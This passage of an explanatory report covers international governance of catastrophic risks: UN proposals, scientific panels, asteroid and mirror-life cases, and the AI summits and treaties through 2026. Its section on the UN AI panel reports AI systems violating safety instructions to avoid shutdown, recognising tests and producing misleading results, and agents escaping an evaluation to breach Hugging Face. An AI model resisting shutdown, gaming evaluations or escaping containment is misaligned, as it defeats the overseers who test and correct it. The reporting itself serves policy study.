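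The budget committee had to choose between funding this post and funding work that benefits people alive today, who can object to cuts. Some people think the UN needs such an official precisely because it is in a financial crisis. IPI Global Observatory's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80* argues that an envoy could push the reforms beyond short-term fixes, and that may be true.

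Some other parts of the 2021 plan did better. The UN published a Global Risk Report in July 2025, but it relied mainly on an opinion survey rather than the collection of the best thinkers and data that Guterres had described. The UN also has a Futures Lab, which helps its staff with long-term planning. It was supposed to set up a network of officials responsible for future generations by 30 June 2026, but an undated entry in its tracker still lists that task as "In progress". The Trusteeship Council remains idle. Giving it a new purpose would probably require amending the UN Charter, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block an amendment by refusing to ratify it.

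Five years after *Our Common Agenda*, extinction-scale risks as a class have no staffed office with a budget, which was the test proposed at the start for whether a risk is getting attention. States agreed to review the Pact in 2028, which gives supporters another date to work towards.

### Stronger proposals

Researchers have suggested arrangements that go well beyond an envoy. The lawyer Grant Wilson (not the Wilson of Boyd and Wilson) outlined a treaty in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies Through International Law* (2013). Farquhar and colleagues raised the possibility of a dedicated UN office in *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* (2017), published by the Global Priorities Project in Oxford. Luke Kemp, who mapped the governance of these risks with Rhodes, has joined colleagues in arguing for "tail risk treaties", which would impose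 stronger duties once a warning sign appeared. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some technologies would require policing the entire world.

| Proposal | Powers | Members | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson's treaty | Expert review; binding rules for scientists, laboratories and publications | States that ratify it | None: restrictions can start before anyone has proved harm |
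| UN office for existential risk | Coordination and advice | All UN members | None: it works continuously |
| Tail risk treaties | Stronger duties that states agree in advance | Parties to a treaty on the hazard concerned | An agreed early warning sign |
| Envoy or forum for future generations | Advice, advocacy and exchange of good practice | All UN members | None: it works continuously |
| Bostrom's global policing | Surveillance, and force to stop any person or state | Every state | A technology that makes mass destruction easy, though the system must exist beforehand |

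Wilson's treaty would cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. It rests on the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act against a serious danger before the science is certain. The treaty would set up a body of experts to assess the technologies, give the public a right to information, and provide for oversight of what scientists publish. The bird flu experiments show why he included publications, since a paper that explains how to make a virus more transmissible can be dangerous even if the virus never leaves the laboratory. But the same paper may help others recognise a dangerous strain in nature. The precautionary principle doesn't settle that conflict by itself, because forbidding the research may be dangerous too.

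The Oxford proposal is much more modest. An office could collect information, write reports and remind other agencies of the worst cases without any state giving up control of its weapons or laboratories. Farquhar and colleagues presented the office as one of several ways to build international support. Their other two main recommendations were exercises for a severe engineered pandemic and rules for research on solar geoengineering. So even people who saw these risks as one class expected much of the practical work to be done one hazard at a time.

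A tail risk treaty is meant to be agreed before a crisis, when states may accept a strict duty more readily because it seems unlikely ever to apply and nobody knows who would bear most of the burden. The warning sign that triggers the duty is hard to choose, because it has to be measurable, difficult to dispute and early enough to be useful.

Asteroid monitoring comes closest to a working example. Sundaram and Mani describe an international network that acts when an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth exceeds 1%. Asteroid 2024 YR4 passed that threshold soon after its discovery in late 2024. The network alerted governments and organised more observations, which had ruled out the danger by April 2025. But passing the threshold only led to alerts and more observations, and nobody could have hidden the asteroid. A company or an army with a dangerous AI system could conceal the warning sign,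 and a government that stood to lose from the stricter rules would have a strong reason to dispute that sign.

Representatives for future generations would approach extinction-scale risks by speaking for the victims. Wales, Hungary and Finland have had such guardians, and Guterres also mentioned a UN commissioner or a group of global guardians as options. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford has published a proposal to pair the envoy with a UN Forum on Future Generations, which would help countries carry out the Declaration and learn from each other. Preventing extinction would fall within the mandate, since extinction would leave no future generations to represent, but it could easily be neglected. A representative would also have to deal with climate change, education and much else, and might reasonably spend most of the time on problems that governments already recognise.

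Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but humanity may one day draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his best-known example, anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. If one person in a million wanted to use one, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people, and the police would have to stop nearly all of them, which ordinary policing can't do. Bostrom's argument is that if such a technology is invented, survival would require constant surveillance of everybody and a global authority strong enough to prevent states from sheltering the danger or using it against each other.

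He did not claim that such a technology exists, and he acknowledged that the system could serve a tyrant. This objection is serious because a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, which makes it an extinction-scale risk in the broad sense. Anyone who proposes the system has to show that it would reduce the total risk. That depends on how likely a black ball is compared with a permanent dictatorship, and nobody has a good estimate of either. States would also have to build the system before the invention, when they had the least reason to accept it.

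### Whether one body should cover all of them

There is a case for a single body even without global policing, because many of the same obstacles make all these risks hard to govern, including free-riding, the lack of reward for prevention and the absence of past cases. An office that learned to deal with these obstacles for one hazard could apply the lesson to another. The US Congress has already treated the risks as a class. A 2022 law requires an assessment of dangers ranging from pandemics and nuclear war to supervolcanoes and emerging technologies, although Sundaram and Mani found its criteria for choosing them unclear.

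A general mandate would also last longer than a list of specific technologies. Nanotechnology was one of Wilson's three technologies in 2013, but it is not among the usual candidates today. Someone needs to track such changes, and no one at the UN currently has that job.

One argument against grouping these risks is that the technical work on each has little in common. A nuclear inspector who can account for the plutonium in a plant would be of little use in a virology laboratory. If one organisation handled all of them, a dispute over nuclear weapons could delay work on pathogens. The money might do more good in an existing body, such as the tiny support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention. The officials Nathan and Hyams interviewed also tended to distrust top-down designs.

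Supporters can answer most of these objections by proposing a smaller body, without inspectors or laboratories of its own. It could compare the hazards, publish the gaps it found and ask the specialised agencies what they had done about them, much as Stauffer and colleagues wanted existing organisations to plan together. Officials might also trust an arrangement that grew out of offices they already knew. But a body this small would have roughly the same powers as the envoy, whom member states have so far declined to fund.

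### Whose values define the class

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raised a different objection in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that a small and unrepresentative group decided which risks belong in the class, and that the group's values are built into the definition. They didn't deny that humanity could go extinct or that governments should try to prevent it.

The part of the definition that goes beyond extinction causes trouble because deciding whether an event would permanently ruin humanity's prospects requires a view of what those prospects are. Bostrom and other founders of the field had in mind a very large and technologically advanced future, so a world that stayed peaceful but stopped developing could count as a catastrophe, though many people would not see it as one. Bostrom even classed ageing as a global catastrophic risk, which Sundaram and Mani trace to transhumanism,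 the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Cremer and Kemp worry most about how governments would use such a definition, because an immense imagined future can seem to justify almost any emergency power.

Some evidence suggests that the group is narrow. Sundaram and Mani searched the English-language academic literature and found that authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8% of it, while 1.1% came from Africa. They found no institution in Asia or Africa that worked explicitly on these risks as a class. The search would have missed work in other languages and work under other names, so the real imbalance is probably smaller, though still considerable.

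One reply is that a narrow field can still be right, since whether a pathogen could kill everyone doesn't depend on the nationality of the researchers. Another is to restrict the class to events that could kill all or most people, which nearly every moral view condemns. That removes much of the dispute about humanity's potential, but not the dispute about how much to spend on a remote chance of extinction when the same money could prevent a likelier disaster that would kill millions.

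Cremer and Kemp wanted a wider range of people to take part in such decisions. The General Assembly, where every state has a vote, could approve the list of risks that a UN office works on. This would answer part of their objection, though governments don't always represent their citizens. It would also let the nuclear powers press to have their own weapons taken off the list.

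## Agreeing on the facts through international scientific bodies

The General Assembly can vote on which risks a UN office should cover, but a vote can't establish how dangerous each one is. States usually try to settle such questions through an international scientific panel. Its members review published research, normally without doing any of their own. They judge how strong the evidence is and write down what scientists agree on, what they dispute and what nobody knows yet. Governments also have their own advisers, but rival states have little reason to trust each other's, and many states have too few experts to check a foreign claim.

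A panel's influence depends largely on who appoints its members, whether governments have to approve its text, whether it may recommend policy, and how often it reports.

### The climate panel as the reference design

The UN's weather and environment agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and people designing a new panel usually use it as their starting model. Its 195 member governments and observer organisations nominate scientists as authors, and a bureau elected by the governments chooses among the nominees. A full assessment takes five to seven years. The authors are allowed to describe what a policy would probably achieve, but not to tell governments to adopt it.

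Governments accept the long technical report as a whole, but they approve its summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, with the authors in the room. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters, but they can't stop governments from leaving a finding out. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed charts from one summary that grouped countries' emissions by income. Some governments feared the charts would be used against them in climate negotiations. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read.

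This procedure makes it hard for a government to dismiss a sentence it has approved. In 1995, the oil exporters Saudi Arabia and Kuwait fought the IPCC's finding on whether humans were changing the climate. The summary ended up with the cautious phrase "discernible human influence", but both countries had accepted it.

A seven-year assessment is too slow for AI. A panel that started one when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 would not finish until late 2029.

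### The UN's panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025 and gave it much more freedom than the IPCC has. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's findings need no UN review or approval. Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied. Secretary-General Guterres recommended 40, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allow at most two members from any one country or employer, exclude UN staff, and require members to disclose conflicts of interest.

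The United States and China each have two members on the panel. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments, while 117 states voted in favour. The United States therefore rejected the panel before it began, although its agreement matters most because American institutions host about 75% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters.

The panel must publish a report every year and can add shorter briefs at any time. Like the IPCC, it is not allowed to prescribe policy. It is also not allowed to consider military AI, so it can't assess, for example, the use of AI in nuclear command systems. Its members think this also excludes chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military.

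They elected two co-chairs on 3 March 2026: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. After meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online, they published a preliminary report on 1 July.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems. It was mainly concerned about AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. Scientists can't guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions, and in laboratory tests some systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested and can produce misleading results, so a good test score is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The panel added that developers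 reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which would make control even harder.

Ressa said that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). No member had to endorse every point. Requiring consensus tends to keep out the worst scenarios, which usually have the least evidence, so it is significant that the panel included loss of control. The panel also described an "evidence dilemma," in which it may be too late to act on a danger by the time governments have good evidence of it.

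The panel worked quickly on its first brief, which assessed the breach of Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. It published the brief on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI confirmed its part in the breach. The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said three conditions had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

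The panel offered two possible explanations for the incident. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, in which case better containment would help. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. In that case, stronger containment might work only until an agent learned to plan around it. One incident can't show how common such behaviour is. The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable.

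### How it differs from the International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs an older project, which governments commissioned at a 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, England. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

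The Safety Report covers the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. The UN panel covers a much wider range of subjects, including jobs, schools, farming and the languages that AI serves badly. This leaves less room for catastrophic risk but gives more governments a reason to read the result. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Few of them would see a report commissioned at a British summit as their own.

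Agreement between the two bodies is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because they share a chair and the UN panel repeatedly cites the Safety Report, including on misaligned AI and on how much safety depends on developers' goodwill.

| Body | Who chooses the scientists | Do governments approve the text? | May it recommend policy? | How often it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | A bureau elected by governments, from nominees | Yes, the summary line by line | No | Every five to seven years, with special reports in between |
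| UN AI panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | No | No | Yearly, plus briefs |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts write it; governments nominate advisers | No | No | Roughly yearly |
| UN panel on nuclear war | The Secretary-General | No; the Assembly considers the finished report | Its task is to draw conclusions and identify gaps in research | Once, in 2027 |

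The UN panel's future is less secure than the IPCC's. The Assembly may decide in 2027 whether to continue the panel's mandate. The panel's first full report is due the same year.

### The panel on the effects of nuclear war

On 24 December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted to commission a study of the effects of nuclear war. Ireland and New Zealand proposed the study, which will be the UN's first of its kind since 1988. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, counts 144 states in favour, including China and eight members of NATO. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against, and most other nuclear-armed states abstained. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* says that France and the United Kingdom reportedly tried to persuade their NATO allies to vote against it too.

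Another study of nuclear war could still be useful, because scientists disagree about how many people would survive one. In 2022, researchers led from Rutgers University estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had found that a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, would send far less smoke into the upper atmosphere than earlier studies assumed and would cool the climate very little. The outcome depends largely on how cities burn and how high the smoke rises, which a scientific panel can examine without taking a position on deterrence.

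The panel's mandate covers the physical and social effects of a nuclear war, including those on climate, health and farming, from the first days to several decades later. The Assembly provided for 21 members. The panel first met in September 2025, and The Japan Times reported that it would divide the work among seven groups and meet every three months. In May 2026, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2026) described a panel of 20 members and said it expected the final report in 2027.

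One of the deputy chairs, Masao Tomonaga, is a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki. He told reporters that the panel hoped to show, "through the power of science", that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race. His experience is a good reason to have him on the panel, but whether nuclear war would cause extinction is one of the questions the panel is supposed to investigate. Governments that voted against the study could quote him as evidence that its members had already decided the answer.

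### Asteroids: facts with an action attached

The asteroid network is the clearest case in which states agreed beforehand what a scientific finding would lead to. In 2013 the General Assembly backed two groups. The International Asteroid Warning Network brings together observatories and others who track asteroids, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings together space agencies that could try to deflect one. Experts in these groups recommended the following thresholds, which do not bind any state:

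| Action | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network warns governments | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Space agencies begin planning possible missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |
| States begin preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |

Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. A month later, its estimated chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1%. Its brightness suggested that it was 40 to 90 metres across, above the 10 metres needed for a warning, and the network issued one on 29 January 2025. It was less clear whether the asteroid met the threshold for planning. The possible impact, eight years away, was soon enough, but the asteroid might have been smaller than the required 50 metres. The space agencies discussed it in Vienna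 in early February and decided to wait for better observations before recommending anything.

NASA's estimate of the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 rose to 3.1% on 18 February 2025 and fell to 0.004% within a week. It stayed well below the 10% at which states should start preparing on the ground.

Astronomers expect the estimated chance of impact to rise and then suddenly fall in such cases. At first they know only that the asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a narrow strip. In a simplified example, the strip is a million kilometres long and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on it. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is roughly 1.3%. If new observations shorten the strip to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%, even though the asteroid hasn't changed course. Once the strip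 no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. Someone who didn't know this might have mistaken February's figures for evidence of a growing danger followed by a cover-up.

2024 YR4 turned out to be about 60 metres across, enough to devastate a city but not to threaten humanity. Rhodes and Kemp estimated that an asteroid would have to be over a kilometre across to directly cool the whole planet. They also worried about the effects of a major partner withdrawing. The United States pays for much of the work. Only states that can contribute to a space mission can join the planning group. Most of the countries that 2024 YR4 might have hit, on a line from northern South America across Africa to South Asia, would therefore have had to rely on others to deflect it.

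Still, the rules worked as intended. Several institutes used the same observations to calculate the probability independently, and the first action took few resources, so a false alarm did little harm. Nobody can calculate the probability of losing control of an AI system this way.

### Mirror life: a warning before the technology exists

Many of the molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which has not yet been made, would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating one unless convincing new evidence showed it to be safe. They thought the first was probably at least a decade away.

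The immune systems of people, animals and plants recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or destroy a mirror bacterium. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it either. It could feed on nutrients that have no handedness, and an engineer could give it the means to digest others. If it grew outside the laboratory, it might spread through many ecosystems with little to stop it.

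The evidence is necessarily indirect, since it comes from experiments with individual mirror molecules and from what biologists know about immunity. A mirror bacterium might be too weak to survive in the wild. Some chemists also worry that alarm about whole organisms will hold back work on mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The 38 scientists supported that work and wanted to stop only research aimed at creating a living mirror cell.

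Scientists have so far done more about the warning than governments have. Kate Adamala, one of its lead authors, had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave up the project. She did so without any rule requiring it, while many treaties have failed to change conduct. Researchers held further meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee, which can only advise, recommended a moratorium the same year.

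No treaty specifically covers mirror life. The Biological Weapons Convention would prohibit a state from building a mirror bacterium as a weapon, because it covers all biological agents made for hostile purposes. It wouldn't prohibit a laboratory from building one out of curiosity, although an escape could be just as dangerous. Scientists warned about mirror life early enough for governments to act before any company or army had invested much in it, but because the warning came so early, governments feel little urgency.

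### When states only take note

Approving a scientific text doesn't oblige a government to act on it. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming that they had asked the IPCC to write. Two months later, at climate talks in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report and wanted only to "note" it. As a compromise, the conference welcomed the report's "timely completion".

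Governments have even less obligation to act on the AI panel's findings. The panel presented its preliminary report in July 2026 at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting without regulatory powers. At the launch, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026), but no state had to respond to the report.

Governments could agree that certain findings would trigger a specific action. A probability threshold wouldn't work as the trigger for AI, but an observable event might. For example, whenever an AI agent breaks out of a test and enters someone else's systems, the developer would have to suspend similar tests until outsiders have investigated. The Hugging Face breach would have met that condition. As with a tail risk treaty, governments would need to agree on the wording beforehand.

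The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, links science to regulation more closely. Its parties must review their controls at least every four years using scientific assessments. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds every party. But governments had already agreed to limit the chemicals when they accepted this procedure, and they have no comparable agreement on AI.

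## Choosing a forum and a legal form: the case of AI

Governments that want an agreement on AI have to decide who will negotiate it and whether it will be a binding treaty or soft law. They can invite all 193 UN members, a club of like-minded states, or only the few states that build the most capable systems. Since 2023 they have tried several combinations of forum and legal form, but none has produced a rule on catastrophic AI risks that binds the United States or China.

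The main argument for involving every UN member is legitimacy. An AI disaster could kill people in countries that had no part in building the system, and governments are more willing to apply rules they helped to write. However, talks among 193 states are slow, and many of those states worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. A club of states that already agree on a lot can work faster, and it can keep unsafe products out of its markets. But if the states where the leading developers are based don't join, the club can't directly stop those developers from building a dangerous system.

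Talks among the states that build a technology have the best chance of restraining it, and they can be quick. In July 1963, after years of failing to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning all but underground tests. It took effect that October, and most other states joined later. But France and China, which were still developing their arsenals, refused to sign and later tested in the atmosphere, China until 1980. A small forum for AI would also let two rivals decide how much risk everyone else has to bear.

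Choosing a legal form involves a similar compromise. A treaty still binds a state after its government changes, unless the state withdraws, but an American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify one. Leaders can agree on a declaration in a day, but their successors can ignore it.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits began with a fairly small group of countries that included both leading AI powers. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether by accident or on purpose.

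At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers agreed to work out the point at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. Their examples of such capabilities included helping someone make biological weapons and evading human oversight. Twenty-seven countries and the EU supported the ministers' statement. China took part in the meeting but didn't sign. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

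The Paris summit of February 2025 was mostly about access to AI, jobs and energy use, and its declaration only referred back to the earlier safety commitments. About 60 countries signed, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security.

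In New Delhi in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations, again including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in favour of "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. It relied on voluntary projects and contained nothing specific on catastrophic risk. The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, said at the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it imposed no obligations.

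The number of states signing the declarations roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the declarations' content on catastrophic risk nearly disappeared. Signature counts are therefore a poor measure of success. The trend doesn't prove that strong wording drives states away, since each host invited different countries and chose different subjects. India, for example, had good reasons to emphasise development.

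The early summits had some practical results. Britain and the United States set up public institutes to test advanced models around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other countries followed. The institutes formed an international network, which governments still use. Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report. Soft law can change what governments do, at least when it gives them a task and they fund the work.

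### A binding treaty with wide exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, negotiated the first binding international treaty on AI and opened it for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. But the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members, and it didn't have them by the end of 2025.

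The treaty would require its parties to make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They would have to assess risks and consider banning or suspending uses that are incompatible with those values. The treaty does not limit how capable a system may become.

The treaty's exemptions matter more for extinction risk than for most of its other concerns. It does not cover national defence, and states don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research and development on systems that aren't yet in use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each state may choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures".

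A laboratory could therefore develop an extremely dangerous model, and the treaty might not apply until the model was released. This gap matters because the agents in the Hugging Face breach escaped from a test. A government could argue that such a test falls under the exception for testing that affects people's rights, but the decision would then rest with the government that wants the laboratory to succeed.

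The United States signed the treaty after its negotiators won the flexibility they wanted on private companies, but has not ratified it. China didn't take part in the negotiations. A regional human rights body was probably the wrong forum for controls on the most advanced AI, though it may still work well for its members' purposes, such as preventing abuse by police forces and welfare offices.

### The United Nations and the American refusal

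In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every UN member, along with a scientific panel on AI. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports Secretary-General Guterres as saying that 111 of the participating countries had never been in any discussion on AI before. Their participation makes the forum considerably more legitimate, but the Dialogue covers only non-military AI and ends with a summary by its co-chairs, so a government can attend without agreeing to anything.

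Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly that September, compared with three in 2017. On 23 September, France chaired a Security Council session on AI, a subject the Council had first met on in 2023.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "labs in San Francisco alone" must not make the most important decisions. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports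 that Yoshua Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the UN's AI panel, called the dangers "real and imminent".

President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and Kratsios repeated this to the Council the next day. Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that Kratsios saw no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures, and warned that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance". He wanted each country to legislate for its own people.

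A reasonable argument for this position is that voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly but not a global regulator, whose mistakes would affect every country at once. Kratsios didn't claim that AI needs no oversight. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he pointed to the government's work with laboratories on testing new models, its cybersecurity clearinghouses and existing criminal law.

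Regulating AI country by country works badly for a risk that crosses borders, and it gives very little protection to countries with no AI developers of their own. Barbados can decide which AI systems its banks may buy, but it can't decide how a laboratory in California trains a model, and an escaped AI agent could attack those banks even if they had never bought it.

China took a different position. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. It's hard to know how much oversight China would accept, because it risks little by supporting oversight while the United States refuses. An offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be more convincing than statements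 of support.

The United States and China can each veto any order on AI in the Security Council, so the Council is mainly useful for getting the relevant governments to listen to the same warning. The American refusal did not rule out all cooperation, since Washington was willing to discuss AI incidents directly with Beijing and Kratsios accepted international cooperation to share good practice.

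### Declarations without the two leading AI powers

Other governments acted without waiting for Washington to change its position. On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), where "frontier" means the most advanced. The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They ask companies for mandatory testing before release and governments for shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and call states together when an AI system crosses a capability threshold.

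That is more demanding than anything in the New Delhi declaration. But the leaders only asked states to explore the institution, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that they didn't specify thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent from the launch. By November, 32 states and the Commission supported the call, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

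On 9 November French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video, for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) adds that evaluators are to look closely at loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. Developers promised to admit qualified independent experts and to build in ways to shut their systems down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm in other countries.

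Six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the Paris Call on the first day. Google, Meta and China did not. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part but the United States didn't sign either. She also quotes the French safety group CeSIA, which thinks the text is too weak. It sets no shared limit on risk, so two laboratories could both keep their promises while accepting very different chances of a disaster. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they can sell in a country's market. If large markets required this, the Paris Call would have force without a treaty.

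Guterres suggested an AI summit in September. He thought it essential to involve governments, companies, scientists and civil society, Business Standard reported. He and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. It had more than 250 participants, but its organisers had planned no negotiated outcome and left out military AI. The United States was due to send a senior diplomat, while China was expected to be represented by experts.

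At Bridgetown, Guterres called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. He wanted states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He proposed compatible national approaches rather than a treaty or the single global regulator that Washington had rejected. But Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence that either Washington or Beijing had committed to the framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade them.

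| Text | Content on catastrophic risk | Support | Leading AI power that did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Warning of "catastrophic" harm | 28 countries and the EU | Neither |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Plan to define thresholds for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Reference to earlier commitments | About 60 countries | United States |
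| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing specific | 88 countries and organisations | Neither |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, September 2026 | Human control; possible institution with capability thresholds | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Both |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Evaluation for loss of control and weapons misuse; shutdown mechanisms | Six countries and ten companies on the first day | Both |

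PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed in June that a coalition led by the United States set rules and standards for AI. Unlike the Finnish and French initiatives, this coalition would include the country with the most advanced AI companies. But China would be unlikely to follow rules written by its rival's allies, and the American government would have to want to lead the coalition. The G20 may be the more promising small forum, because the United States and China both belong to it. Britain has said it will put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027.

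Some critics think governments are wasting time by looking for a forum at all. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, objected to the Finnish-Norwegian call because a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws on AI companies and computer intrusion, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) made similar demands on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. He wanted every country to license AI systems, halt the most dangerous research and exclude companies that don't comply.

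A government can enforce its own law without a treaty, and the EU's market is large enough to influence American companies. But a company can keep a dangerous model off the European market and still use it at home. National enforcement is a good start and would give negotiators something to coordinate, but it doesn't replace an agreement with the states where the developers work.

### How long treaties take

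A lot of evidence supports the complaint that treaties are slow. The dates below run from the first serious proposal to entry into force, though which proposal counts as the first serious one is partly a matter of judgement.

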